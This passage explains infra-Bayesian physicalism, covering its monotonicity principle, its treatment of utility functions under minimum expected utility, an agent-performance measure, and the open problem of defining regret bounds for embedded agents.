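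When an agent makes its beliefs more specific, its conclusions about which programs run should become more specific too. The original transform had this property, but the changed one does not. Suppose the agent with the lamp works out that the output is 1. Its hypothesis now allows only the pair (1, on), so α is {1} and the world runs the program. A moment ago, the agent was certain that the world did not run it, and nothing about the lamp has changed. This reversal is partly excusable because, as Kosoy and Appel observe in another context, an agent is part of the physical world, so whatever it has learned is now a fact about the state of that world. But the agent's earlier certainty was still a mistake, and the original transform would not have produced it.

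Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning. An agent can discover that a program is running by observing its effects, but it can never search everywhere and confirm that the program is not running.

### How much of the utility function survives?

In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy cited infra-Bayesian physicalism as proof that the problem of ontology can be solved without giving up utility functions. She acknowledged the monotonicity principle as a caveat, but the theory now has a version without that principle, which strengthens her claim. In the theory, the agent has a real utility function, with a fixed set of inputs that no discovery in physics can make obsolete.

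Besides changing the inputs, the theory replaces ordinary expected utility with the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions, so the averaging rule that Lewis and Jeffrey share no longer holds. If Iris thinks the chance of ice is between 0.3 and 0.9, a prize of 10 if there is ice is worth 3 to her, and a prize of 10 if there is none is worth 1. Together, the two prizes guarantee her 10. Kosoy therefore keeps the utility function but gives up the averaging rule, while Demski does the opposite.

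The proofs so far mostly concern the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel also show that a physicalist agent evaluates its policies exactly as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would if the world divides cleanly into an agent and an environment, and nothing in the environment also runs the agent's program. Nearly all these results are for finite sets of programs and physical states.

Kosoy and Appel also define a measure of how well an agent does by its own standards. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as the agent's own. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. They see no obvious way to define a physicalist version of AIXI, because the measure depends on the agent's source code and AIXI, being uncomputable, has none. They expect that extending the theory to infinite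 time will make it possible to prove that agents with arbitrarily high finite scores exist.

The largest gap that Ogren identified in 2025 was in the theory of learning. Ordinary learning theory provides regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Kosoy and Appel had listed such bounds as future work, and Ogren wrote that physicalist agents still lacked even a suitable definition of regret. Without one, the theory can specify an embedded agent's goals but cannot guarantee that the agent will learn enough about the world to achieve them.
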